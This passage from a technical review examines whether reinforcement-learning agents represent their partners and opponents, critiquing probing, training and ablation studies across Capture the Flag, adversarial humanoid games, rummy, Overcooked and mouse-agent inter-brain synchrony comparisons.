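where h is the hidden state. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, use conditional information in this way, for example to measure how much an agent's memory reveals about its next action beyond what the current observation does. For networks without memory, conditioning on the whole observation would go too far, because the answer would always be zero bits.

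Holding the target fixed doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe only detects which landmark is nearest the partner. Ruling that out requires testing the probe at moments when the partner is closest to one landmark but ends up on another. Matiisen and colleagues also don't compare their results with an untrained network, and a linear probe on 128 random units might estimate distances fairly well.

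*CoLA* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. It studies two robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models. One arm sends the other a learned message of 64 numbers. In a handover task, a probe read the sending arm's pose from the message almost perfectly, but it did about as well on an untrained control. The arm grips the object firmly, so its joint angles determine the pose almost linearly, and that relationship survives even with random weights. In another task, the control gave evidence that training had made the message carry a marker's colour. A majority vote over each episode identified the colour 73.3% of the time with the trained message and 33.3% of the time, exactly chance, in a model trained with the message channel cut.

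### Teammates and opponents in Capture the Flag

A far larger decoding study appeared in the same year as the landmark experiments. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and a player can tag an opponent to send it back to its base. The agents received only the pixels of their first-person view and game points. Their recurrent networks had one part that updated at every timestep and another that updated more slowly. The agents trained for about 450,000 games with teammates and opponents drawn from a population of 30.

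Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each about five points from the recent past to the near future. They fitted a separate linear probe for each of the resulting 200 features, using 4.5 million game situations. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe ranks a random moment when the answer is yes above a random moment when it is no. Random guessing scores 50%. For the question of whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe on the trained agent's hidden state scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself.

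During training, the agent's hidden state first encoded facts about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and its teammate's situation. This order fits the idea that reward reinforces whatever improves the agent's actions soonest, but a base may also be easier to recognise in pixels than what a teammate is doing.

Some of these facts were encoded in single units. One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag, and another tracked whether an opponent was holding one. The information about the teammate was spread over many units after 45,000 games and was concentrated in one by around 200,000. For each fact, Jaderberg and colleagues searched for the unit and activation threshold that best predicted whether it was true, and called the unit distinctly selective if the prediction was right more than 97% of the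 time. The full agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two.

How impressive 97% is depends on how often the answer is yes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), on whether reward teaches policies to track a hidden state, uses a score that allows for this:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. If a teammate carried the flag 20% of the time, 97% accuracy would be a recovery of 0.85. If it did so 5% of the time, the same accuracy would be a recovery of only 0.4. The AUC scores for the 200 probes are much less sensitive to this problem, and those probes also had an untrained network as a control.

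It is harder to tell what these units respond to, because the game displays the status of the flags on the screen. An agent can therefore learn that someone has a flag without seeing the player or inferring anything. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels most affected the unit for an opponent holding a flag. In their example, the unit was sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents, and, after the carrier had been tagged, to the on-screen display. The unit evidently combines several sources of evidence rather than detecting one particular image, but the fact it represents is public, unlike a player's goal or skill.

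The agents were never explicitly trained to model any of this knowledge, as Jaderberg and colleagues stress, but their training signal was more closely tied to it than the final score would have been. Each agent learned its own reward weights for 13 game events, including a teammate picking up the flag and opponents capturing one. Training a network to predict those rewards directly encourages it to represent who is carrying a flag. The agents also had extra training objectives, such as predicting reward from recent frames. None of the analyses changed a selective unit to test whether the agent then behaved differently toward its teammate.

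### Opponents that exploit what a policy sees

Researchers usually run probes on games against familiar kinds of player. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) looked at what happens inside a policy when its opponent is trained specifically to beat it. The victims were published policies for simulated robots, trained by self-play for at least 680 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps against a fixed victim, with access to the victim's actions but not its weights.

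In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall over, often without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. Masking changes only the runner's information about its opponent, so these results show that the policy uses the opponent's position. This normally helps the runner, but the adversarial blocker exploits it. An ideal Bayesian agent would never do worse for having extra information, so the runner cannot have been interpreting the blocker's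 body as such an agent would.

To see how the attack affected the victims' networks, the researchers recorded the activity of 128 hidden units over 20,000 timesteps of play against a normal opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes typical activity as a blend of 20 bell-shaped clusters, and used it to measure how probable the activity was against other opponents. Adversaries produced the least probable activity. In most of the games, other normal opponents produced activity almost as probable as held-out activity recorded against the original opponent.

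Unusual activity alone did not make a victim lose, however. An opponent that moved at random made the victim's activity almost as improbable as the adversary did, yet it won less than 1% of its games against the runner. In humanoid sumo, even unfamiliar normal opponents made the victim's activity as improbable as the random opponent did. The adversary had found particular patterns that the victim responded to badly, and a general measure of how improbable the activity is cannot identify them.

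This is a warning for decoding studies, even though Gleave and colleagues fitted no probes for the opponent's goals. If an opponent pushes the network's hidden states well outside the range found in ordinary games, a probe fitted on those games will still return an answer, but the answer may no longer mean the same thing. Held-out games against the same opponents can't reveal this problem, so a probe meant to monitor a policy should also be tested on opponents that were not used to train either the policy or the probe. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary beat the retrained runner by tripping it up.

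### Hidden cards

Card games allow a cleaner test in one respect, because an opponent's hand is hidden from the policy but the researcher knows exactly what it contains. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a policy to play two-player Indian rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into runs and sets. Players draw from either a face-down deck or the top of an open discard pile, so some of the cards they collect are public. The policy won 53.9% of games against the strongest search-based program, which tracks its opponent's draws and discards.

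Mohan recorded the activity of the network's last 256 shared units during 6,000 games and fitted a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The baseline was a card-counting rule that treated every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely. The 13 cards the probe ranked most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's actual hand, compared with 37.3% for card counting and 24.9% for random guessing. The AUC was 0.744 for the probe and 0.710 for card counting.

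Mohan's conclusion that the network goes beyond what public information alone can determine can't strictly be right, because the policy has no memory and its 527 inputs contain only its own hand, public information and quantities computed from these. Two rows of the input list the cards that the opponent has discarded and the ones it has picked from the open pile. A card that the opponent picked up and hasn't discarded is certainly in its hand, but the card-counting rule, as Mohan describes it, gives such a card no extra weight. A probe on the raw input could learn to use picks and discards directly, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the network contributes.

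The origin of the feature is also uncertain. Before reinforcement learning began, the policy learned to imitate the same search-based program from 10,000 of its games. That program's moves depend partly on its opponent's draws and discards, so imitation could have taught the network to use them. A second version trained from scratch reached similar strength, and probing it would show whether the feature also develops without imitation.

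*SkyNet* (2026) reports a negative result for another game with face-down cards. A linear regression on the baseline network predicted the total of the opponent's hidden cards no better than always guessing the average, so its R², the share of variation explained, was not positive. R² reached 0.168 for a version with additional training objectives about hidden information when the researchers also conditioned its hidden state on the player's own perspective.

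That failure has at least two possible explanations. The baseline network may have discarded useful evidence, or the players' public moves may contain little information about the hidden cards. Estimating the opponent's total directly from the full public history would help to distinguish between them, since no hidden state computed from that history can contain more information about the total than the history itself. If the best such estimate explained only a fifth of the variation, an R² of 0.168 would be close to the maximum possible.

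In some tasks, a policy may also gain little from inferring anything about other agents. Tessera and colleagues compared policies with and without memory in 37 popular cooperative scenarios, including versions of *Overcooked* and the three-landmark task. Memory reliably improved the results in only 43% of them. The landmark task was one of those it improved, perhaps because successive positions show which way a partner is moving. The networks in the 2018 study had no access to that information. In all the scenarios, though, the trained policies' actions depended to some extent on the past. A policy's memory can therefore hold information about earlier events, and even affect its actions, in a task where a policy without memory would score just as well.

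## Training experiments: changing whether knowledge of the partner pays

A policy can encode information about its partner that doesn't help it earn reward, so decoding that information does not show that the policy learned it because of reward. A stronger test is to train similar agents in settings where knowing the partner improves reward by different amounts, then compare their hidden states. Mon-Williams and colleagues did this in the kitchen game. Their agents clearly learned to adapt to their partners. The evidence that reward also led them to form an internal model of the partner is weaker, because changing the incentive changed what the agents saw and did.

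### A partner with two speeds

The partner in these experiments has two pretrained networks, one for putting ingredients in the pot (task 1) and one for serving soup (task 2). Two numbers, v₁ and v₂, set how many timesteps the partner must wait between actions on each task, so lower numbers mean a faster partner. In training, each number comes independently from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9}, which makes 36 kinds of partner. In testing, the numbers come from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}. Since both sets contain 2 and 3, four of the 25 possible test partners also occur in training.

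The ego agent has a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers, and one extra action that sets which task the partner works on. It trains for 15 million timesteps on a reward for each soup delivered. During the first 5 million it also earns a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking a correct soup, a common aid to early learning. No part of the training objective involves predicting the partner. Three comparison agents each lack one ingredient:

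| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Assigns the partner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Feed-forward | No | Many | Yes |
| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes |
| No-control | Yes | Many | No |

Across five layouts of at most 5×5 tiles, the full agent delivered more soup with the test partners than the feed-forward and single-partner agents did. Its assignments also suited its partners better. The more a partner's speed at task 1 exceeded its speed at task 2, the more time the partner tended to spend on task 1, and this correlation was stronger with the full agent than with the other two. A fixed assignment would produce no correlation, so the full agent's choices must depend on something about the partner.

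Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five networks for each layout and kept the one with the highest return. Each comparison on a layout is therefore between single networks, and it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. Probing all five would show whether the differences between kinds of agent are larger than those between runs.

The ego agent's own speed also mattered. It normally waits two timesteps between actions. A faster ego agent settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. Mon-Williams and colleagues give no figures for this, but the result fits the value-of-information argument, because an ego agent that can do most of the work itself gains little from knowing its partner's strengths.

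### Reading speed from the hidden state

For each layout and each of the three recurrent agents, the researchers recorded 20 games with each of 46 partners. They averaged the agent's hidden state from the start of the game up to timestep t and fitted a linear probe to predict the partner's speed at one task from that average. They did this for both tasks and a range of values of t, and scored the probes with a measure that penalizes larger errors more.

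At the start of a game, the probes were no more accurate than probes fitted on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents. It was highest for the full agent and lowest for the no-control agent, with the single-partner agent in between.

The gap between the full and no-control agents is the main evidence that partner modelling emerges only when it is useful. The single-partner agent fits this explanation less well. It had no reason to infer speed during training, yet its hidden state contained more decodable information about speed than that of the no-control agent, which had encountered many kinds of partner. Some of this information must therefore come from something other than an incentive to infer speed. A fourth agent, with one training partner and no control, would help to measure how much.

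### What else the probes could read

Averaging the hidden state over time could be one source of the probe's accuracy. Suppose a network without memory has a unit that is active whenever the partner is carrying an onion. The unit's activity at a single timestep says little about the partner's speed, but its average over 200 timesteps gives the share of time the partner spends carrying onions, which may well depend on speed. The average also becomes more precise as the game goes on, so the probe's accuracy could rise even though the network has no memory.

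Random numbers are a poor baseline here because they have no connection to the game. A fairer comparison would apply the same averaging to the raw observations, to the feed-forward agent's activity and to an untrained recurrent network. Probing the hidden state at a single timestep would avoid the problem.

Another weakness is that the researchers split the games by random seed, so all 46 partners appear in both the training and the test data. The probe may therefore only need to recognise the partners. A linear classifier on 128 numbers can produce any labelling of up to 129 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way. If each partner's games formed a tight cluster, a probe could learn the right answer for all 46 clusters even if the clusters were not ordered by speed.

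Researchers could test whether the probe detects speed itself by fitting it on some partners and testing it on others. This test would be more informative if the held-out partners had new pairings of speeds that each appear in the fitting data. Researchers could also adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by giving each partner a made-up speed that stays the same in every game. High accuracy on the made-up speeds would mean that the probe can succeed by identifying individual partners.

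The ego agent's own decisions are a more serious problem, as they were in the landmark game, because a probe may decode the current assignment instead of the partner's speed. Suppose the five test speeds are equally common and a partner's two speeds always differ. The partner is faster at task 1 in ten of the possible pairs, and in four of those its speed at task 1 is the fastest of the five. Likewise, a partner that is slower at task 1 has the slowest speed there in four cases out of ten. A probe that decoded only a correct assignment could therefore predict the exact speed at task 1 40% of the time, twice the chance rate.

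The no-control agent makes no such decision, and this difference alone could produce a gap between it and the full agent. Comparing games with the same current assignment and a similar history of assignments would control for this. In those games, a probe should still distinguish a partner slightly faster at task 1 from one much faster if the hidden state encodes speed.

The two agents also received different evidence. The full agent could try its partner at either task whenever it chose. The no-control agent's partner worked on one task and switched to the other halfway through, so that the agent could learn about both. If the switch came halfway through each game, as that purpose suggests, the agent had no evidence during the first half about the partner's speed at the second task, because the two speeds are independent. Researchers could equalise the evidence by overriding the assignments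 in test games and putting both agents' partners on the same random schedule.

Mon-Williams and colleagues altered no hidden states, so they did not test whether the policy uses the information the probes decode. A direct test would take the hidden state from a game with a partner that is fast at task 1 and insert it into a game with one that is fast at task 2. If the policy uses the stored speed, its next assignments should suit the first partner. Both games should have the same assignment when the state is transplanted, or the agent may simply continue with the first game's assignment. The transplant might not change the agent's assignments. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a probe could decode a partner's chosen corridor, but pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction did not change the agent's longer-run behaviour.

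### Changing partners during a game

Another experiment used games of 600 timesteps. In half of the training games, the partner's speeds changed once, at a random point in the middle part of the game. The researchers then tested the agent on three layouts with a partner that was fast at task 1 until timestep 300 and fast at task 2 afterwards.

Soup production dropped after the change and then recovered. The partner spent most of its time on task 1 in the first half of the game and on task 2 in the second. The researchers plotted the hidden states with UMAP, which places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. States from the second half lay near those from games in which the partner had been fast at task 2 throughout.

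The agent clearly adapts within a game, but so would a simple switching rule that responds only to falling output. The delay after the swap could help separate the two explanations, because the agent's old assignment does not suit the partner's new speeds during that time. A probe fitted on games without a swap could be applied to the hidden state at each timestep of the delay. If the decoded speeds changed before the agent reassigned its partner, the probe would have to be using information beyond the current assignment.

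### Blind agents

The last experiment was inspired by blind navigation agents, whose memories turned out to contain maps. Mon-Williams and colleagues removed almost everything from the ego agent's observation except its location, the direction it faces and what it is holding, so it cannot see its partner or the pot. The partner only prepares ingredients. Partners differ in randomness rather than in speed, and the six test partners act at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

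Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The researchers concluded that partner modelling emerges even in blind agents. But they based this only on performance, since they report no probe results for these agents, and neither comparison isolates the effect of knowing about the partner.

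An agent that cannot see the pot needs memory to know how many onions it has added and when a soup might be ready. The very low score without memory may therefore have little to do with the partner. Training with varied partners could also help even if the agent infers nothing about its partner, since an agent often paired with a nearly random partner may learn to do the whole job alone.

The number of onions the ego agent fetches itself is a better measure of adaptation than the soup count with each partner, because a competent partner raises the soup count even when the ego agent ignores it. The researchers expected the ego agent to do more of the work with weak partners, and a consistent difference of that kind would show adaptation. That adaptation could still come from a simple rule, such as taking a dish to the pot and fetching onions if no soup comes out. Probing the hidden state for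 the partner's competence, while holding the ego agent's recent actions and successes fixed, would test for something closer to a partner model.

Blind agents had no control over their partners, so if they do track competence, partner modelling does not require control. Control is not sufficient either, since the faster ego agent had it and still ignored its partner. Control seems to be just one way to make the ego agent's best action depend on its partner.

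### Partner diversity in later experiments

Ordinary training in the kitchen game gives an agent little reason to remember its partner. Tessera and colleagues trained pairs of agents together, so each agent got used to one partner's habits. Memory brought no reliable gain in any of the five original layouts or in any of the 11 they tried from *OvercookedV2*, a later version that hides part of the kitchen from each cook. This makes it more plausible that the varied partners and the power to assign tasks made memory useful to Mon-Williams's agents.

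No group appears to have published a direct replication. In the closest follow-up, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on many kitchen layouts with partners saved at early, middle and late points in their own training. A linear classifier predicted the partner's training stage from the agent's hidden state at each timestep with above-chance accuracy, which rose during the game. This pattern did not appear in an agent trained on varied layouts by playing only with itself. The classifier reads one timestep at a time, so averaging over timesteps cannot explain the rise.

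The two agents also differed in their training objectives. Only the agent with diverse partners had to predict the next state of the kitchen, including where the partner would be. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of this agent without the prediction objective and found that it coordinated less well with unfamiliar agents. Running the classifier on that version would show whether diverse partners are enough to make skill decodable. Zhang and colleagues also applied the classifier to games with human players. The people it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, but the relationship was loose.

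Their behavioural test goes further than the one by Mon-Williams and colleagues because it compares the agent's actions in identical kitchen states. For each state s that the agent often reached with partners of all three stages, they computed

I(A; Z | S = s) = ⅓ Σ_z KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s) )

Here A is the agent's action, Z is the partner's stage, and π̄ is the agent's average action probabilities across the three stages. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for one stage are from that average. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with every partner, and 1.58 bits if each stage leads with certainty to a different action. For all eight agents on all five original layouts, the average result was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels between games.

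In one example, the agent is holding an onion while the upper pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer, apparently leaving the partner to complete the soups. It tends to use the upper pot instead when the partner is poorly trained, which completes at least one soup.

A policy without memory would act the same way in the same visible state, so these differences must come from the agent's memory of the game. That memory may not be about the partner's skill, because games with a weak partner also produce few soups, and a policy might respond to that instead. Comparing games with equal numbers of soups so far would help separate these possibilities.

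Training with diverse partners is not enough to make every learning method produce agents that adapt to new ones. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models to predict actions from long histories of recorded games with many kinds of teammate in the cooking game *OvercookedV2*. When tested with new teammates that followed hand-written rules, the models often scored below random baselines and showed no clear improvement as they gained experience with a teammate. Models that play this badly may have failed to learn the cooking task itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could infer a teammate's traits.

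### Making inference unnecessary

Experiments can also change how useful a partner model is by changing how much the agent can see without one. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents that collect fruit, some of which takes two agents to collect. Teammates want different fruits, and each displays a noisy cue to its goals. The paper compares an agent that chooses its goal from the current observation with one that also has a module trained to predict the teammate's actions.

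The module raised average returns by 5.5% when the cue was nearly noiseless (variance 0.05), by 95.2% when the variance was 1, and by 142.6% when there was no cue. As expected, modeling the teammate helps most when its goals are hard to see. But the module also gave the agent a recurrent memory that the simpler agent lacked. Testing an agent with the memory but no prediction objective would show whether task reward alone could produce much of the same gain.

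Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested the value of inference in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game with conflicting interests. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player a higher reward in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learning agents played half of their games against each other and half against simple programs whose chance of cooperating depended on the previous round. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to work out from play what kind of opponent they faced.

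These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues instead revealed the opponent's identity or program at the start, the agents ended in mutual defection. Agents trained only against another learner, without the varied programs, also ended in mutual defection. Revealing the opponent is a cleaner manipulation than removing control over a partner, because it keeps the same mix of opponents and removes only the need to infer who they are. Weis and colleagues measured behaviour and fitted no probes, so their results do not show how the agents stored what they learned about an opponent.

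A kitchen version could show the agent its partner's speeds throughout training and hide them in the test. If agents develop a partner model because they need to infer speed, this agent should adapt less well than one that never saw the speeds. However, it could also adapt less well because the missing input is unfamiliar.

The same experiments show that adapting to others can leave an agent open to exploitation. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to work out, during a game, the best response to each program it played, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward.

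## Comparisons with mouse brains: shared activity and the removal of partner-related units

Unlike the kitchen experiments, which did not alter the agents' hidden states, two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) removed parts of their agents' activity that varied with the other agent. The agents then chased or cooperated less, which is good evidence that they used information about each other's positions. Both studies also recorded brain activity in pairs of mice and applied similar analyses to mice and agents. The evidence is much weaker for the larger claims drawn from that comparison, that shared activity drives social behaviour and that brains and networks work on the same principles.

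### A chaser and an explorer

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents to play a pursuit game on a 10×10 grid. The chaser earns reward for colliding with the explorer, and both agents earn reward for visiting new tiles. Each agent observes its own tile, and the other agent's tile when it is within a 7×7 field of view. Each agent has its own recurrent network of 256 units, which chooses among four moves, and the two networks share no weights. Ten pairs trained for 20,000 iterations of 4,000 timesteps each.

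Another ten pairs trained on a non-social version of the game, in which collisions earned no special reward and the agents' observations left out the other agent's tile. These agents learned to explore, but they collided about as often as untrained agents. In the social version, the chasers learned to follow the explorers and keep them in view. The explorers' reward rose steeply at first, then fell as the chasers improved.

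A classifier could tell from a social agent's hidden state whether a collision was happening and whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. It could not identify the other agent's behaviour from a non-social agent's hidden state, which is expected because the non-social networks never received the other agent's position.

### Splitting two networks' activity into shared and unique parts

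The main analysis treats the two networks as one system and looks for patterns of activity that rise and fall together in both. The method, partial least squares correlation, starts from two tables, X for the chaser and Y for the explorer. Each table has one row per unit and one column per timestep, and each row is rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Multiplying the tables gives the cross-covariance matrix

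C = XYᵀ / T

where T is the number of timesteps. The entry in row i and column j is the correlation between the chaser's unit i and the explorer's unit j, so the matrix has 256 × 256, or 65,536, entries.

A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, then breaks this matrix into pairs of patterns:

C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

The first columns of W_X and W_Y contain the weights for two sums, one over the chaser's units and one over the explorer's. These sums have the largest covariance of any pair with weights of the same overall size. The second columns give the strongest pair whose weights are at right angles to those in the first columns, and so on. The diagonal of Δ lists the strength of each pair, from largest to smallest.

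Two slowly changing signals can covary by chance. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues shifted one record in time relative to the other by a random amount, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each shift preserves the rhythm of both records but breaks the link between them. A pair counts as a shared dimension if both its covariance and its correlation exceed 97.5% of the values from the shifted records. Counting stops at the first failure, so if pairs 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass, there are three shared dimensions. The unique subspace contains all activity at right angles to the shared dimensions.

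For example, suppose the chaser and the explorer each have a unit that is active whenever the other agent is in view. If the two fields of view have the same shape and each is centred on its agent, these units switch on and off together, and the method will pair them. A chaser unit that responds to nearby unvisited tiles may have no counterpart in the explorer, and it will then contribute only to the unique subspace.

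The researchers had developed this analysis for mice. They recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour, while two mice interacted freely. Shared dimensions appeared when the mice were together and disappeared when a divider separated them. These dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other cells, and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons, which excite them.

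Trained social agents likewise had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social agents, and the activity in their top pair was more strongly correlated. The paper's abstract describes shared dynamics as emerging along with social interaction, but the evidence is a comparison between two kinds of fully trained agent. During training, the researchers instead tracked how much of the chaser's activity the explorer's behaviour explained.

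This analysis used only the four-dimensional part of the hidden state that affects the choice of move. It measured how much of that part's variance the explorer's behaviour explained beyond what the chaser's own behaviour explained. This amount rose substantially during training in social chasers and fell in non-social ones. Social chasers with a larger amount also collided with the explorer more often.

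The chaser's improving behaviour could account for some of that rise. A chaser that has learned to follow keeps the explorer in view for longer, so its network receives the explorer's tile at more timesteps. The explorer could then explain more of the variance even if the network's response to each observation hadn't changed. To rule this out, researchers could feed the same recorded observations to the network at every stage of training.

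### What shared activity can come from

Two networks can have correlated activity only because they receive the same input. When the chaser and the explorer can see each other, both networks receive the same two tiles in opposite order, and any networks that respond to those tiles will have correlated activity. The same concern applies to *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), since models in conversation process much of the same text.

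To test this explanation, the UCLA team let non-social agents see each other, either within the usual field of view or across the whole arena. These agents had almost no shared dimensions, so common input alone is not enough to produce them. But an input can produce correlated activity only if the networks respond to it. The non-social agents' reward gave them no use for the other agent's position, and training penalised large weights, so the connections from that input had probably shrunk. The social agents' shared dimensions may therefore still consist of responses to common input.

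Coordinated movement could also produce shared activity. The researchers report that identical actions could not account for the agents' shared dimensions. In the mice, they tracked 75 features of posture and movement and separated coordinated behaviour from the rest. The partner's uncoordinated behaviour accounted for 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. All the tracked behaviour of both mice explained only about 28% of the shared activity in GABAergic neurons, so the partner's uncoordinated behaviour explained roughly 6% of it. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the other mouse, though the effect is small.

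A shared dimension also need not represent the other agent. If the explorer's network tracks the chaser's tile, that activity will covary with the chaser's representation of its own location, and the method will count that self-location as shared. The researchers' best evidence that shared dimensions do concern the other agent is that the other agent's behaviour explained more of the top shared dimension than of the whole hidden state, even after they discounted the agent's own behaviour. Shared activity is different from self-other overlap, a training objective that pushes a single network to represent itself and others in similar ways.

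The finding holds for more than one game and more than one type of network. Shared dimensions also appeared in a task that rewarded both agents for meeting, in a coin-collecting game that mixes cooperation with competition, and in a pursuit game in which the agents saw images. The agents in the coin game and the image-based game used two other kinds of recurrent network.

### Removing the shared dimensions

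Shared dimensions could be a by-product of interaction that has no effect on what the agents do. To find out, Zhang and colleagues removed the chaser's top ten. If the columns of P are those ten directions, the operation replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

before the network computes its next move. This is the same operation as removing a single probe direction, applied to ten directions at once.

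The altered chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away on average. All three changes were statistically significant, but the paper shows their size only in plots. As a control, the researchers removed 25 random directions that did not overlap with the shared ones and together accounted for about as much variance. This did not significantly reduce social behaviour, so the effect did not come merely from removing that much variance.

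The experiment removed the information in those dimensions as well as the synchrony, and the loss of information is enough to explain the result. A chaser that cannot use the explorer's position will chase badly regardless of the activity in the explorer's network. UCLA Health's press release, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, nevertheless describes the result as direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions".

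Chasing does not require synchrony. The researchers also tested trained chasers against an agent that moved at random and had no hidden state for the chaser's activity to synchronise with. The social chasers still collided with it more than the non-social chasers did. The shared dimensions probably matter because they carry information about where the other agent is, and they are shared because the explorer's network carries much of the same information.

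The random control is also limited because it matched the shared dimensions for variance but not for their influence on the chaser's moves, and directions with high variance can have almost no effect on the output. After the removal, the researchers measured only collisions, time in view and distance. Counting new tiles as well could have shown whether the chasers had lost the ability to pursue or had become worse at moving around in general.

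### Two agents that must act together

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied cooperation instead of pursuit. Two mice stood on either side of a transparent, perforated divider, each with a port to poke with its nose. Both received water if they poked within a set time of each other. The researchers shortened this time from 3 seconds to 0.75 seconds over training. After training, 76% of pairs coordinated better than chance. When an opaque divider blocked their view, successful trials fell and misses rose.

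In the version for artificial agents, a barrier splits an 8×8 grid into two halves. Each agent has a poke port near the top of its half and a water port near the bottom, and both ports move to random tiles after every success. The agents must reach their poke ports within two timesteps of each other before they can collect water. The reward for an episode is

Reward = 4N_correct − 0.5N_miss − 0.1N_steps

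where N_correct counts the joint pokes followed by a drink, N_miss counts the pokes made alone, and N_steps counts all timesteps without a poke or a drink. The 4 points for a success consist of 2 for the poke and 2 for the water.

Waiting carries only a small penalty under this rule, because the agent loses 0.1 points in an ordinary timestep whether it moves or stands still. Suppose an agent is beside its port while its partner is six steps from the other port. If the agent poked immediately, it would lose 0.5 points and earn nothing, while waiting for the partner could lead to the full 4 points. If the partner were also beside its port, poking immediately would be best. The agent's best action therefore depends on the partner's distance, so tracking it can increase the agent's reward. The agent doesn't have to infer or remember this distance, as it would a kitchen partner's speed, because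 the network's input includes the coordinates of both agents and both poke ports.

Before this cooperative phase, the same agents trained in a solo phase, in which each could poke and drink alone. The reward in the solo phase was 4 points per completed trial, less 0.1 per timestep. Each phase lasted 4,000 iterations, and each agent again had its own 256-unit recurrent network. This design isolates the effect of the incentive better than the kitchen experiments did, because the input included the partner's coordinates in both phases and only the reward rule changed. However, the cooperative phase always came second, so training time is a confound. A comparison group that stayed in the solo phase for another 4,000 iterations would show whether the extra training mattered.

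The cooperating agents depended on the partner's coordinates. Deleting these coordinates from the input sharply reduced successful trials in the cooperative task but had no effect when each agent worked alone. Agents trained without the coordinates from the start learned to poke and drink but never learned to cooperate.

The networks also predicted future reward. In the cooperative phase, predicted reward rose around the time the partner poked, but only when the agent was one or two steps from its own port. When the agent was three or more steps away, too far to arrive in time, the partner's poke affected the prediction no more than it did in the solo phase. This suggests that the networks had learned to combine the partner's action with the agent's own position, as the reward rule requires.

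### Variance that only the partner explains

Cooperating agents tend to approach their ports together, so a unit that seems to track the partner's location may track only the agent's own. Jiang and colleagues separated the two with a measure of unique variance. They first used the locations of both agents to predict the activity of the network's units, with a form of linear regression that can handle correlated predictors. They then shifted the partner's trajectory in time, which breaks its link to the activity, and repeated the regression. The partner's share of the explained variance is

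(V − V_p) / (V − V₀)

where V is the variance explained by both trajectories, V_p is the average after shifting only the partner's, and V₀ is the average after shifting both. The agent's own share comes from shifting its own trajectory instead.

For example, suppose the two trajectories explain 50% of the variance. This falls to 46% when the partner's trajectory is shifted, to 30% when the agent's own is shifted, and to 10% when both are. The partner's share is then 4/40, or 10%, and the agent's own share is 20/40, or 50%. The remaining 40% is shared, because either trajectory could account for it.

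The partner's share was higher in the cooperative phase than in the solo phase, and the agent's own share was lower. Jiang and colleagues take both changes as a sign that partner information is important for cooperation. But the fall in the agent's own share is hard to interpret, because it can happen even if the network encodes the agent's location exactly as before. When agents start to move in step, more of the variance could come from either trajectory, and that variance counts toward neither share.

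The rise in the partner's share is more convincing, because increased coordination would tend to lower that share too. In the mice, the partner's share fell substantially when the opaque divider was in place. It was also higher just before a successful poke, when the partner's position mattered, than while the mice were drinking.

### Hold units and proceed units

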